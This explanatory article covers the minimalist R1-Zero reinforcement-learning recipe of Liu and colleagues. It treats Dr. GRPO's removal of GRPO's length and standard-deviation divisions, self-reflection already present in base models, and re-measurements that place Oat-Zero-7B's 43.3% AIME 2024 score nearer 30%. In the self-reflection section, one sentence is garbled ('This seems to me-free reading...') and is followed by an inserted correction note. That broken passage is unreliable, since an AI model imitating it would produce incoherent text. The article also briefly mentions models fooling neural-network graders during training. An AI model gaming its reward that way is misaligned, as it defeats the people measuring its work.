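# The minimalist R1-Zero recipe of Zichen Liu and colleagues and its AIME 2024 result

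## Background: reinforcement learning on a base model

The minimalist R1-Zero recipe is a short procedure for improving a language model's mathematics by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a freely downloadable model with about seven billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. They reported that the resulting model, Oat-Zero-7B, answered 43.3% of the questions in AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. The recipe is named after DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a far larger model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had presented two months earlier.

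### Imitation and reward

A chatbot starts as a base model, which is a network trained only to continue text. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or part of one) from the text so far. This training does not mark questions as things to answer. Given an algebra problem, a base model may solve it or write more problems, because many web pages contain lists of problems.

Liu and colleagues measured how often base models try to answer a question instead of just continuing the text. They gave six base models 500 bare questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, judge whether each response tried to answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, tried to answer least often. The Qwen2.5 models tried every time, which is unexpected for base models. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba had trained them on questions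 followed by their answers.

Developers usually begin turning a base model into an assistant with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect questions with good written answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each token of those answers, so that it learns to imitate them.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no written answers to imitate. The model produces several attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable and the worse ones less probable. For mathematics, the reward can be verifiable, meaning that a fixed rule computes it. Liu and colleagues used a very simple rule that gives 1 if the response contains the correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A program applies this rule without human grading. Because the rule doesn't check the reasoning, a muddled derivation that reaches the correct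 answer gets the full reward.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the small laboratories

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reported the result of skipping SFT. The company ran reinforcement learning directly on the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3-Base, using the GRPO algorithm and two rule-based rewards, one for a correct answer and one for placing the reasoning between prescribed tags. It avoided neural networks as graders because a model can find ways to fool them during long training. Average accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. With a majority vote among 64 answers to each question, accuracy reached 86.7%. Reinforcement learning on a base model without prior SFT has since been called R1-Zero-style training.

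The changes in the model's responses during training attracted at least as much attention. Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model began to go back over its own steps. Midway through an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote: "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek-AI presented such behaviour as spontaneous, brought out by the right incentive without anyone teaching it.

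Few laboratories could check this on the original model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Just running it takes sixteen H100-class processors, according to the hardware notes that Liu and colleagues published with their code. Most reproduction attempts started with the Qwen2.5 models because they were already good at mathematics and came in sizes down to half a billion parameters.

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, posted SimpleRL-Zero on 25 January, having run many of the experiments before DeepSeek published. They wanted to know whether a small model would behave like DeepSeek's and how much data it would need. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only 8,000 MATH problems, and its average over five benchmarks rose from 30.2% to 48.8%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same problems lowered the average to 26.5%. That comparison probably overstates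 the advantage of reinforcement learning a little, because the kind of solution the model imitates clearly matters. When the group first fine-tuned the model on long worked solutions to those problems and then ran reinforcement learning, the average reached 50.9%.

PRIME-Zero, another 7B model from the same base, came out of a project that also rewards intermediate steps. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) focused on scale instead in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They used PPO, an older and more standard algorithm, with simple rule-based rewards, and reported beating DeepSeek's own R1-Zero-style run on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in a tenth of the training steps.

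By February, then, several groups had the accuracy gains, and most of them believed they had the aha moment too.

### The paper and its two questions

Zichen Liu and seven co-authors work at Sea AI Lab, the National University of Singapore and Singapore Management University. On 7 February 2025, six of them published *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which argued that the "aha moment" was present "at epoch 0", before any reinforcement learning. The full group's paper on the minimalist R1-Zero recipe followed on 21 March, together with models and code. The first arXiv version is dated 26 March, and a revised version is dated 6 October. Liu and colleagues give the paper's venue as the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), and it also received an honourable mention for best paper at a workshop on AI for mathematics in July.

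The paper examines the two components of R1-Zero-style training separately: what the base model can already do, and what the algorithm adds. Studying the base model led the group to revisit the aha moment. Studying the algorithm led them to a flaw in GRPO and to a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, which the recipe uses.

### Self-reflection before any training

For the February post, Liu and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 500 MATH questions from base models in several families, at ten different temperatures, and searched the responses for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Qwen2.5 models produced the most of these phrases, while Llama-3.1-8B produced none. Many of the reflections were useless, and the group called these "superficial self-reflections". In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflections appeared in responses that ended in a wrong answer, and some changed a right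 answer to a wrong one.

They also offered a more mundane explanation for the growth in length, one that requires no moment of insight. In a small number-puzzle experiment, the reward was 0.1 for a well-formatted wrong answer and 1 for a right one. Up to step 88, the model mostly learned to finish in time and use the right format, which cut out long failures and shortened the average response. After that, retrying increased the reward, and length surged.

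None of this involved DeepSeek's own model. In the March paper, Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 MATH questions and found a fair number of self-reflections there as well, including "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." To limit false positives, they counted a case only when a keyword search and GPT-4o-mini both identified it.

This seems to me-free reading of the DeepSeek story hold up in outside work, though the behaviour is rare.

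*Correction: the sentence just above is garbled and should be deleted. It should read: "Outside work supports the finding, though the behaviour is rare."*

*From Emergence to Control* (2025) found that a pretrained model self-reflected in about 0.6% of cases on a MATH test set. Liu and colleagues counted a question as reflective if at least one of eight responses contained self-reflection. At a rate of 0.6% per response, that rule would flag roughly one question in twenty, so their counts make self-reflection look more common than it is in a single response.

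Reinforcement learning changes how often a model self-reflects. Liu and colleagues found more self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero than in its base model, although in nearly half of their comparisons the reflective responses were no more accurate than the others. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, found a bigger shift in Mistral-Small-24B, where checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about 50% of responses.

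That last figure depends on GPT-4o's labels, which may be unreliable. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that automated judges can reverse the trends that human labellers see. They also counted the word "wait" in 18 R1-Zero-style runs from base models that lacked it. The word stayed nearly absent in 17 runs, including the one that trained the Mistral model, while accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points across all 18. A model can check its work without writing "wait", so the count and the GPT-4o figure can both be right.

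*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) makes a theoretical case for giving reinforcement learning more credit. It divides a response into proposing an answer and deciding whether to keep it, and argues that rewards train both skills evenly while SFT does not. This would explain why a rare habit becomes more common under reinforcement learning, but it does not contradict Liu and colleagues' narrower point that the base model already had the habit.

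### Benchmarks and ways of counting

Liu and colleagues tested their models on five sets of questions. Except for AMC, the sizes below come from *AlphaOne* (2025), a paper on reasoning models that uses the same benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Questions | Content | Value of one question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | Invitational competition for strong school students | 3.3 points |
| AMC | 83 | Easier competition from the same series | 1.2 points |
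| MATH500 | 500 | Selection from the MATH collection | 0.2 points |
| Minerva Math | 272 | Undergraduate science and mathematics from MIT courses | 0.4 points |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | Olympiad mathematics, English and text only | 0.15 points |

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program can check them by exact match, as *SOD* (2026) notes. The AMC scores of Liu and colleagues fit the 83 questions from 2022 and 2023 in the *Dataset Card for AIMO Validation AMC*, rather than the set of 40 that many papers use. Their 62.7%, for instance, is 52 out of 83. Their overall average gives each benchmark equal weight, so the 30 AIME questions count as much as the 675 from OlympiadBench.

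A score also depends on how many answers the model writes to each question. Under greedy decoding, the model always chooses the most probable next token, so it gives one answer per question. If it samples tokens instead, its answers to the same question vary. Avg@k is the accuracy averaged over k sampled answers to each question, and pass@k is the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the k.

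*Sharpen Without Search* (2026) reports four sampled answers from untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each of 60 AIME problems. Ten of the 240 answers were correct, so avg@4 is 4.17%. The correct answers covered eight problems, so pass@4 is 13.33%.

Pass@k helps indicate whether reinforcement learning can get started. If a model never reaches a correct answer, every reward is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. Liu and colleagues therefore measured pass@8 on their base models. All the models found enough correct answers to learn from, and the Qwen2.5 models did best.

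Liu and colleagues computed their final scores using greedy decoding with a limit of 3,000 tokens. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, contrast this single answer per question with the 64 that DeepSeek averages for its smaller models. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the two methods can give very different scores. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B themselves and got 40.0% on AIME 2024 from a single sampled run, but an average of 24.0% over 32 runs.

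### Two results, two kinds of evidence

The 43.3% score is 13 correct answers out of 30, from one model in one greedy run. How much the score means depends on how lucky that run was and on what was in Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training data, which Alibaba has not published.

The paper's other main result is that Llama-3.2-3B gains more from reinforcement learning after extra mathematical pretraining. Liu and colleagues found this by training versions of the model with the same algorithm and varying the pretraining, using datasets they could name. The comparison would still hold if the 43.3% on AIME 2024 came from a lucky run, but it does not confirm that score.

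## The training recipe and the reasoning behind Dr. GRPO

The recipe trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH questions rated 3 to 5 out of 5 for difficulty. Liu and colleagues wrap each question in the Qwen-Math template, which adds a fixed instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. The model writes several answers to each question, and Dr. GRPO updates it using their 0/1 rewards. Training took 27 hours on eight A100 processors, or 216 GPU-hours. DeepSeek-R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours on the faster H800, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025).

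Liu and colleagues left out the commonly used KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting from its starting point. The penalty makes sense when a neural network supplies the reward, because that network is only accurate on text similar to its training data. A rule that checks final answers doesn't have this weakness. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed for a reference copy of the model. They limited answers to 3,000 tokens because the Qwen2.5-Math models can only handle about 4,000 tokens at once, including the question.

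The number of answers per question, batch size and learning rate used for the 7B model are less certain. Liu and colleagues give a training command on the front page of their code repository, with eight answers per question, a batch size of 128 and a constant learning rate of 0.000001. But that command trains the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with a different template and a 12,000-question MATH set. Sea AI Lab's model card for *Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Oat-Zero* confirms the algorithm, questions and template but lists none of these three settings. The 7B run may well have used the same values as the 1.5B command.

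### Choosing the template and the questions

Liu and colleagues tested how templates and questions interact when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is trained with Dr. GRPO. They combined each of four question sets with the Qwen-Math template, with no template, and with DeepSeek's R1 template, which asks for the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags.

| Question set | Questions | Content |
|---|---|---|
| ORZ | 57,000 | Large, varied mix that includes AIME and MATH problems |
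| MATH | 12,000 | High-school competition problems |
| GSM8K | 8,000 | Grade-school word problems |
| ASDiv | 2,000 | Basic arithmetic |

With a suitable question set, the model averaged about 40% over the five benchmarks after training with any of the three templates. With the R1 template, which fits this model badly, accuracy levelled off lower when the question set was narrow. With the Qwen-Math template, training on the grade-school problems of GSM8K gave the best final result and nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests.

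It seems unlikely that a model could learn competition mathematics from grade-school word problems, so Liu and colleagues conclude that training mostly reinforced correct reasoning the model could already do. They also warn that a badly fitting template lowers the starting score, so part of the later gain is just recovery. The experiment doesn't really explain why the 7B recipe trains on MATH, since GSM8K did best at 1.5B with the same template that the recipe uses.

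Other base models depend far more on the prompt. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained OLMo-2-0425-1B, a small open base model, on GSM8K with GRPO. With only the question in the prompt, the model started at 0.23% accuracy, so nearly every group of eight answers was entirely wrong and gave no training signal. After 80 steps, one run had reached 8.9% and another 1.3%. With three worked examples in the prompt, it reached 52.6% with the same training.

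### GRPO and its two divisions

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO needs a baseline, an estimate of how well the model should expect to do, and usually trains a second neural network to supply it. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and uses their average reward instead. It then maximises

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{S_i(\hat A_i)}{|o_i|}\right],\qquad S_i(A)=\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)$$

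where *S*ᵢ adds up the contributions of the tokens in answer *i*, and the advantage of that answer is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *G* is the number of answers in the group, |*o*ᵢ| is the length of answer *i* in tokens, *R*ᵢ is its reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. The ratio ρ is a token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that generated the answer. It starts at 1, and clipping removes the incentive to push it outside a narrow band. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training on a correct answer makes all its tokens more probable, including useless ones.

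Liu and colleagues object to the division by |*o*ᵢ| and the division by the standard deviation.

Dividing by length gives each answer the same total weight, so each token in a longer answer gets a smaller push. Liu and colleagues call the resulting effect the length bias. The model learns to keep correct answers brief, because short ones get a stronger push per token. Its wrong answers tend to grow longer, since the penalty on each token shrinks as the answer lengthens.

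They found the same division in five open-source implementations of PPO, including the code behind SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every text sample has the same length. If so, several groups that reported growing responses after DeepSeek's paper had a length bias in their code too.

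Dividing by the standard deviation causes a difficulty bias. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all are wrong, so the division enlarges the advantages most for those questions. In a group of eight answers with one correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the advantages. With four correct, it is 0.5 and the division doubles them.

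Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what this does when rewards are 0 or 1. If *k* of *G* answers are correct, the standard deviation is

$$\sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Leaving length aside, GRPO's update for a question is σ times the difference between the average direction that favours the correct answers and the average that favours the wrong ones. Without the division by σ, the factor is σ². Other things being equal, an evenly split question therefore moves the model most under either rule, and a question with one correct answer in eight gets 66% of that weight under GRPO and 44% without the division. Neither rule produces an update when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen for 44% of the problems in one large mathematics collection, given groups of eight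 and the success rates of Llama-3.1-8B.

Extra weight on very hard questions may help, and the word "bias" makes it sound worse than it is. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 questions without a language model, giving each question its own adjustable success rate. GRPO raised the success rate on the hardest quarter to 0.99, compared with 0.88 without dividing by σ. Part of that gap may come from step size, since σ² is always smaller than σ.

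### A worked example

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25.

The table shows the resulting weight on each token, in thousandths. Dr. GRPO's code divides by a constant, here the 3,000-token limit.

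| Answer | GRPO advantage | GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO advantage | Dr. GRPO weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 500 tokens | +1.73 | +3.46 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Wrong, 500 tokens | −0.58 | −1.15 | −0.25 | −0.083 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.25 | −0.083 |

If one wrong answer is four times as long as another, GRPO gives each of its tokens a quarter of the penalty that a token of the shorter answer gets. Dr. GRPO gives each token in both answers the same penalty, so the longer answer as a whole gets four times the penalty of the shorter one.

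The weights in the Dr. GRPO column are much smaller overall, which makes the algorithms awkward to compare at a single learning rate. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that dropping the standard deviation shrinks the advantage by nearly a factor of three in a group of eight with one correct answer. Dropping the length division without substituting a constant makes the loss thousands of times larger. Liu and colleagues note that other constants also work but change the size of the gradient.

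### Deriving Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO keeps the same sum over tokens, *S*ᵢ, and removes both divisions:

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}S_i(\tilde A_i)\right],\qquad \tilde A_i=R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)$$

Liu and colleagues derive this from the goal of maximising the expected reward. A standard result, the policy gradient, gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters θ:

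$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(q,o)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o\mid q)\right]$$

The algorithm samples an answer *o* to question *q*, finds the change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more probable, and scales the change by the reward. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of the tokens' log probabilities, with no division by the number of tokens.

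The next step is to subtract a baseline *B* from the reward, which makes the estimate less noisy. As long as *B* doesn't depend on the sampled token, this leaves the average direction unchanged. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is 0, so the baseline's contribution averages out to nothing. Liu and colleagues use the group's mean reward as the baseline and arrive at

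$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\tilde A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})\right]$$

The standard deviation never enters. Dr. GRPO puts this advantage into PPO's clipped objective.

There is a small hitch. The group mean includes the reward of the very answer it is supposed to judge, so it isn't independent of that answer. Liu and colleagues deal with this by relating their advantage to REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), an older method that compares each answer with the average of the *other* answers:

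$$\frac{G}{G-1}\,\tilde A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

In the worked example, a correct answer is compared with seven others, one of which is correct. Its RLOO advantage is 1 − 1/7 = 0.857, and its Dr. GRPO advantage is seven eighths of that, or 0.75. The learning rate can absorb this constant factor, so Dr. GRPO is nearly RLOO with PPO's clipping.

### Objections to "unbiased"

Before any clipping, Dr. GRPO's expected update is therefore (*G* − 1)/*G* times the true gradient, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives. With eight answers per question, the update is one eighth too small. This does no harm, because the shortfall is the same for every question. Clipping can change the gradient less evenly, because it can discard part of it once the model has moved away from the version that generated the answers.

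A more serious complaint is that Dr. GRPO's gradient estimate can be right on average but still very noisy. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the method as reducing bias but increasing gradient variance. Long answers carry more total weight, so a few of them can dominate an update. *VL Norm* (2025) proposes a different weighting that keeps the estimate unbiased while minimising its variance, and reports better results than the alternatives it tested.

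*On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) gives a reason to keep GRPO's division by length. It finds that safe training needs smaller steps as answers get longer, and Dr. GRPO lacks the length division that makes them smaller. It also finds that GRPO's other division makes the updates overshoot as accuracy approaches 100%.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), on training AI agents, gives some practical support. Its training averaged the loss over all tokens in a batch, which also gives long answers more weight, and sometimes became unstable when a batch contained many long wrong answers. The remedy was to average within each attempt first, which, for a single written answer to a mathematics question, is the same division that Liu and colleagues removed.

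### The comparison on a small model

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model, using the R1 template and questions from the MATH training set. Under both algorithms, responses grew longer as the reward rose. After the reward had nearly stopped improving, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On the five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. GRPO also produced longer responses than Dr. GRPO on a Llama model.

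This is decent evidence that GRPO's divisions make wrong answers longer for no benefit. Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects, though the theory clearly suggests that the division by response length is responsible.

The evidence that the length bias makes responses longer is weaker for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose growing responses prompted the argument. Liu and colleagues measured response lengths for that model and its base model, leaving out responses that hit the length limit. Average length grew about eightfold for both correct responses, from 621 characters to 4,965, and wrong ones, from 1,039 to 8,206. If the length bias had driven most of the growth, wrong responses should probably have grown faster than correct ones. The test isn't decisive, because a model generates each response before it is marked right or wrong, so a tendency to write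 at length could spread to all of them. Liu and colleagues say only that the bias may have contributed.

Liu and colleagues don't report running the full 7B recipe with GRPO. Their training script switches between the algorithms with a single setting, so the comparison would have taken roughly another 216 GPU-hours. Without it, the 43.3% on AIME 2024 can't count as evidence that Dr. GRPO is better than GRPO. Accuracy barely differed between the two on the small model, so GRPO might have done about as well on the 7B model.

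### Later tests

Other groups have mostly tested dividing by the standard deviation, and with simple right-or-wrong rewards they usually find that it hardly matters. Mistral's *Magistral* (2025) compared dividing by the standard deviation within a group, dividing by it within a larger minibatch, and not dividing, and found no significant difference in benchmark scores or in the growth of response length. Khatri and colleagues ran a similar comparison on an 8B model, in a study that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, and all three versions performed about the same. They conclude that such details mainly affect how fast a model reaches its performance ceiling.

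The effect of removing the standard deviation can depend on the training data. *Part I* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Zihe Liu at Alibaba, trained Qwen3 base models on easy and hard problems. On easy problems, removing it made training more stable and more effective, because the rewards soon became nearly identical and dividing by their tiny standard deviation made the updates too large. On hard problems it made little difference. The standard deviation they removed was computed over a whole batch, so the result concerns oversized updates more than GRPO's uneven weighting of questions.

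The effect of removing the division also depends on the reward. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) finds that removal helps when a neural network supplies noisy, finely graded rewards, but has little effect when rewards are sparse and free of noise. The recipe's 0/1 reward is sparse. Removal can worsen results when training combines several rewards. *GDPO* (2026) reports five training runs of a 1.5B model on calling software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. Average accuracy was 29.26% without the division and 30.18% with it, and the share of correctly formatted outputs was 0% without it and 76.33% with it.

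Liu and colleagues' proposal to replace the length division with a constant divisor has been tested less. The Alibaba group and Khatri and colleagues compared other ways of averaging, but neither group tried a constant divisor. The Alibaba group found that averaging over all tokens worked better for base models, while GRPO's averaging within each answer generally worked better for models that already had instruction tuning. Khatri and colleagues got the highest performance ceiling by averaging over all the tokens generated for each question.

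Hou compared Dr. GRPO with GRPO at a very small scale, in 80-step runs on the 1B model. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% with two random seeds, and a single GRPO run reached 52.6%. Four variants, including one that replaced only the length division, averaged between 49.7% and 53.7%. Hou considers the differences to be within the noise between seeds, which seems right. This fits the view in *Recent reasoning research*, a post in the Interconnects newsletter, that how a team batches and runs its training often matters more than the algorithm's details.

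### Adoption

Dr. GRPO has spread, often with only one of its two changes. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, follows Liu and colleagues in omitting the division by the standard deviation, but divides the loss by the total number of tokens in the batch. This rule comes from DAPO, another 2025 revision of GRPO, and gives every token in a batch equal weight, although the divisor changes from batch to batch. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes its training as Dr. GRPO and uses a similar mixture. *CUA-Gym* (2026) trains models of up to 397 billion parameters to operate computers, and omits the division by the standard deviation because it amplifies noise when a group's results are nearly uniform.

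*ENIGMA* (2025) uses the "dr_grpo" loss from TRL, a widely used training library. This loss divides by a fixed constant, but *ENIGMA* also keeps the division by the group's standard deviation. The documentation page *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* for another library, nano-verl, lists separate Dr. GRPO settings for using the constant divisor, turning off the standard deviation and turning off the KL penalty. So if a model card only names "Dr. GRPO", readers can't tell which divisions the developers removed.

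## The AIME 2024 score and its re-measurement

The recipe's best-known result is Oat-Zero-7B's score on AIME 2024. Liu and colleagues compared the model with its base model and with other 7B models. They used one greedy answer per question, with a limit of 3,000 tokens except where the table gives a different limit. One average covers all five benchmarks, and the other excludes AIME.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Average | Average without AIME | AMC | MATH500 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
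|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen-Math template | 16.7 | 26.5 | 28.9 | 38.6 | 50.6 | 9.9 | 16.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, no template | 20.0 (printed as 0.2) | 38.2 | 42.7 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 21.3 | 34.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 16.7 | 45.1 | 52.3 | 53.0 | 83.6 | 29.8 | 42.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero-7B | 26.7 | 46.6 | 51.6 | 60.2 | 78.2 | 27.6 | 40.3 |
| PRIME-Zero-7B | 16.7 | 48.0 | 55.9 | 62.7 | 83.8 | 36.0 | 40.9 |
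| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 13.3 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 47.0 | 79.2 | 31.6 | 44.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, 8,000 tokens | 13.3 | 45.9 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 82.4 | 31.6 | 47.9 |
| **Oat-Zero-7B** | **43.3** | **51.4** | **53.5** | **62.7** | **80.0** | **30.1** | **41.0** |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 10.0 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 26.2 | 60.1 | 23.0 | 23.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 8,000 tokens | 33.3 | 54.7 | 60.0 | 68.4 | 88.1 | 35.9 | 47.7 |

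On AIME, the base model solved 5 questions with the Qwen-Math template and SimpleRL-Zero-7B solved 8, against Oat-Zero-7B's 13.

Liu and colleagues called the result a new state of the art for a 7B base model. That claim is fair only among models that weren't trained to imitate another model's answers. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by fine-tuning the same base model on DeepSeek-R1's long answers, and it does badly in the table because the token limit cuts its answers off. When Hochlehnert and colleagues allowed it about 32,000 tokens, it averaged 52.3% on AIME 2024. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) reports in *FIPO* that reinforcement learning alone has since taken a 32B Qwen base model to a peak of 58.0%.

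### What 13 out of 30 can show

For a score of 13 out of 30, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, is about 27% to 61%. It reflects the uncertainty from treating the 30 questions as a sample of those the exam could have contained, so it would be just as wide if a second greedy run gave identical answers.

Comparing two models question by question is more sensitive, but it still doesn't clearly distinguish Oat-Zero-7B from SimpleRL-Zero-7B. In the most favourable case, Oat-Zero-7B would have solved all eight questions that SimpleRL-Zero-7B solved, plus five more. A sign test, which calculates how often a fair coin would favour one side this strongly, then gives a p-value of 0.06. The evidence for Oat-Zero-7B's eight-question lead over the base model is stronger, with a p-value of 0.008 in the equivalent case.

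Oat-Zero-7B's claim to be the best model of its kind also depends on a handful of AIME questions, because its lead in the five-benchmark average comes from AIME. PRIME-Zero-7B trails it by 3.4 points overall but leads by 2.4 points without AIME. PRIME-Zero-7B matches or beats it on AMC, MATH500 and Minerva, and is 0.1 points behind on OlympiadBench.

### The untrained model's score

The gain also depends on the baseline. With the Qwen-Math template, the untrained model averages 26.5%, and training appears to add 24.9 points. When the same untrained model gets the question with no template, it averages 38.2%, which reduces the gain to 13.2 points, about half as much.

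The untrained model averages 0.0% with DeepSeek's R1 template, so a less careful paper could have used that baseline and reported a much larger gain of more than 50 points. Liu and colleagues deserve some credit for publishing both baselines and saying that the higher one reflects the base model's ability more faithfully.

Their table misprints the higher baseline, giving the untrained model 0.2% on AIME 2024 without a template. That score is impossible with one answer to each of 30 questions. The printed average of 38.2% requires an AIME score of 20.0%, or six correct answers. The untrained model therefore answers only one more AIME question correctly than in the lower baseline, and training still adds seven correct answers.

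Critics in 2025 often complained that reinforcement-learning papers understated their baselines, and argued that better prompts, sampling settings or answer parsing could sometimes match a reported gain without any training. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain on MATH500 only brought it up to its own score without a template. An understated baseline explains part of Oat-Zero-7B's gain but clearly not all of it, because the trained model also beats the stronger baseline on every benchmark.

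### Re-measurements by other groups

Two groups retested Oat-Zero-7B and its base model. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs on AIME and AMC and three on the other benchmarks, with sampling settings tuned for each method and a limit of 4,096 tokens. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, sampled 32 answers per question on AIME and AMC at a temperature of 0.6, and one per question on the other benchmarks. Each cell below gives the base model's score followed by Oat-Zero-7B's.

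| Benchmark | Liu and colleagues, base without template | Hochlehnert and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 43.3 | 20.7 → 28.0 | 11.5 → 33.4 |
| AIME 2025 | not tested | 8.7 → 8.8 | 4.9 → 11.9 |
| AMC | 45.8 → 62.7 | 56.2 → 66.2 | 31.3 → 61.2 |
| MATH500 | 69.0 → 80.0 | 64.3 → 79.4 | 43.6 → 78.0 |
| Minerva | 21.3 → 30.1 | 17.3 → 34.4 | 7.4 → 34.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 → 41.0 | 29.0 → 43.8 | 15.6 → 43.4 |

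Outside AIME, all three groups report similar scores for the trained model, between 78% and 80% on MATH500 and between 41% and 44% on OlympiadBench. The untrained model's MATH500 score varies by 25 points, so most of the disagreement about how much training helped comes from the baseline.

The AIME 2024 score is the exception. Both re-measurements are well below 43.3%, at 28.0% and 33.4%, or about eight and ten questions.

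Ordinary variation between sampled runs doesn't explain the gap very well. The ten runs by Hochlehnert and colleagues had a standard deviation of 3.1 points, which puts 43.3% almost five standard deviations above their average. But a greedy run doesn't sample its answers at random, and its single answer to each question can happen to be right unusually often. Differences in prompts, grading code and hardware may matter too. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that another 7B model's AIME 2024 score changed by up to 6 points between computing clusters.

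The model that Zeng and colleagues trained from the same base shows a similar gap. It scored 40.0% in a single run but averaged 24.0%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 22.7%. Oat-Zero-7B's usual accuracy on this exam is probably closer to 30% than to 43.3%.

The gain over the base model on AIME 2024 also shrinks in the ten-run test, to 7.3 points, or about two questions. It is still too large to be explained by sampling noise, since the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points after averaging ten runs.

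On AIME 2025, held after Alibaba released the base model, the gain in the same test was 0.1 points. With similar noise, the test could easily have missed a true gain of 2 points, but it would have detected a gain of 7. Hochlehnert and colleagues call this a troubling sign of overfitting. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the model, beat Oat-Zero-7B on four of the six benchmarks, mostly by small margins.

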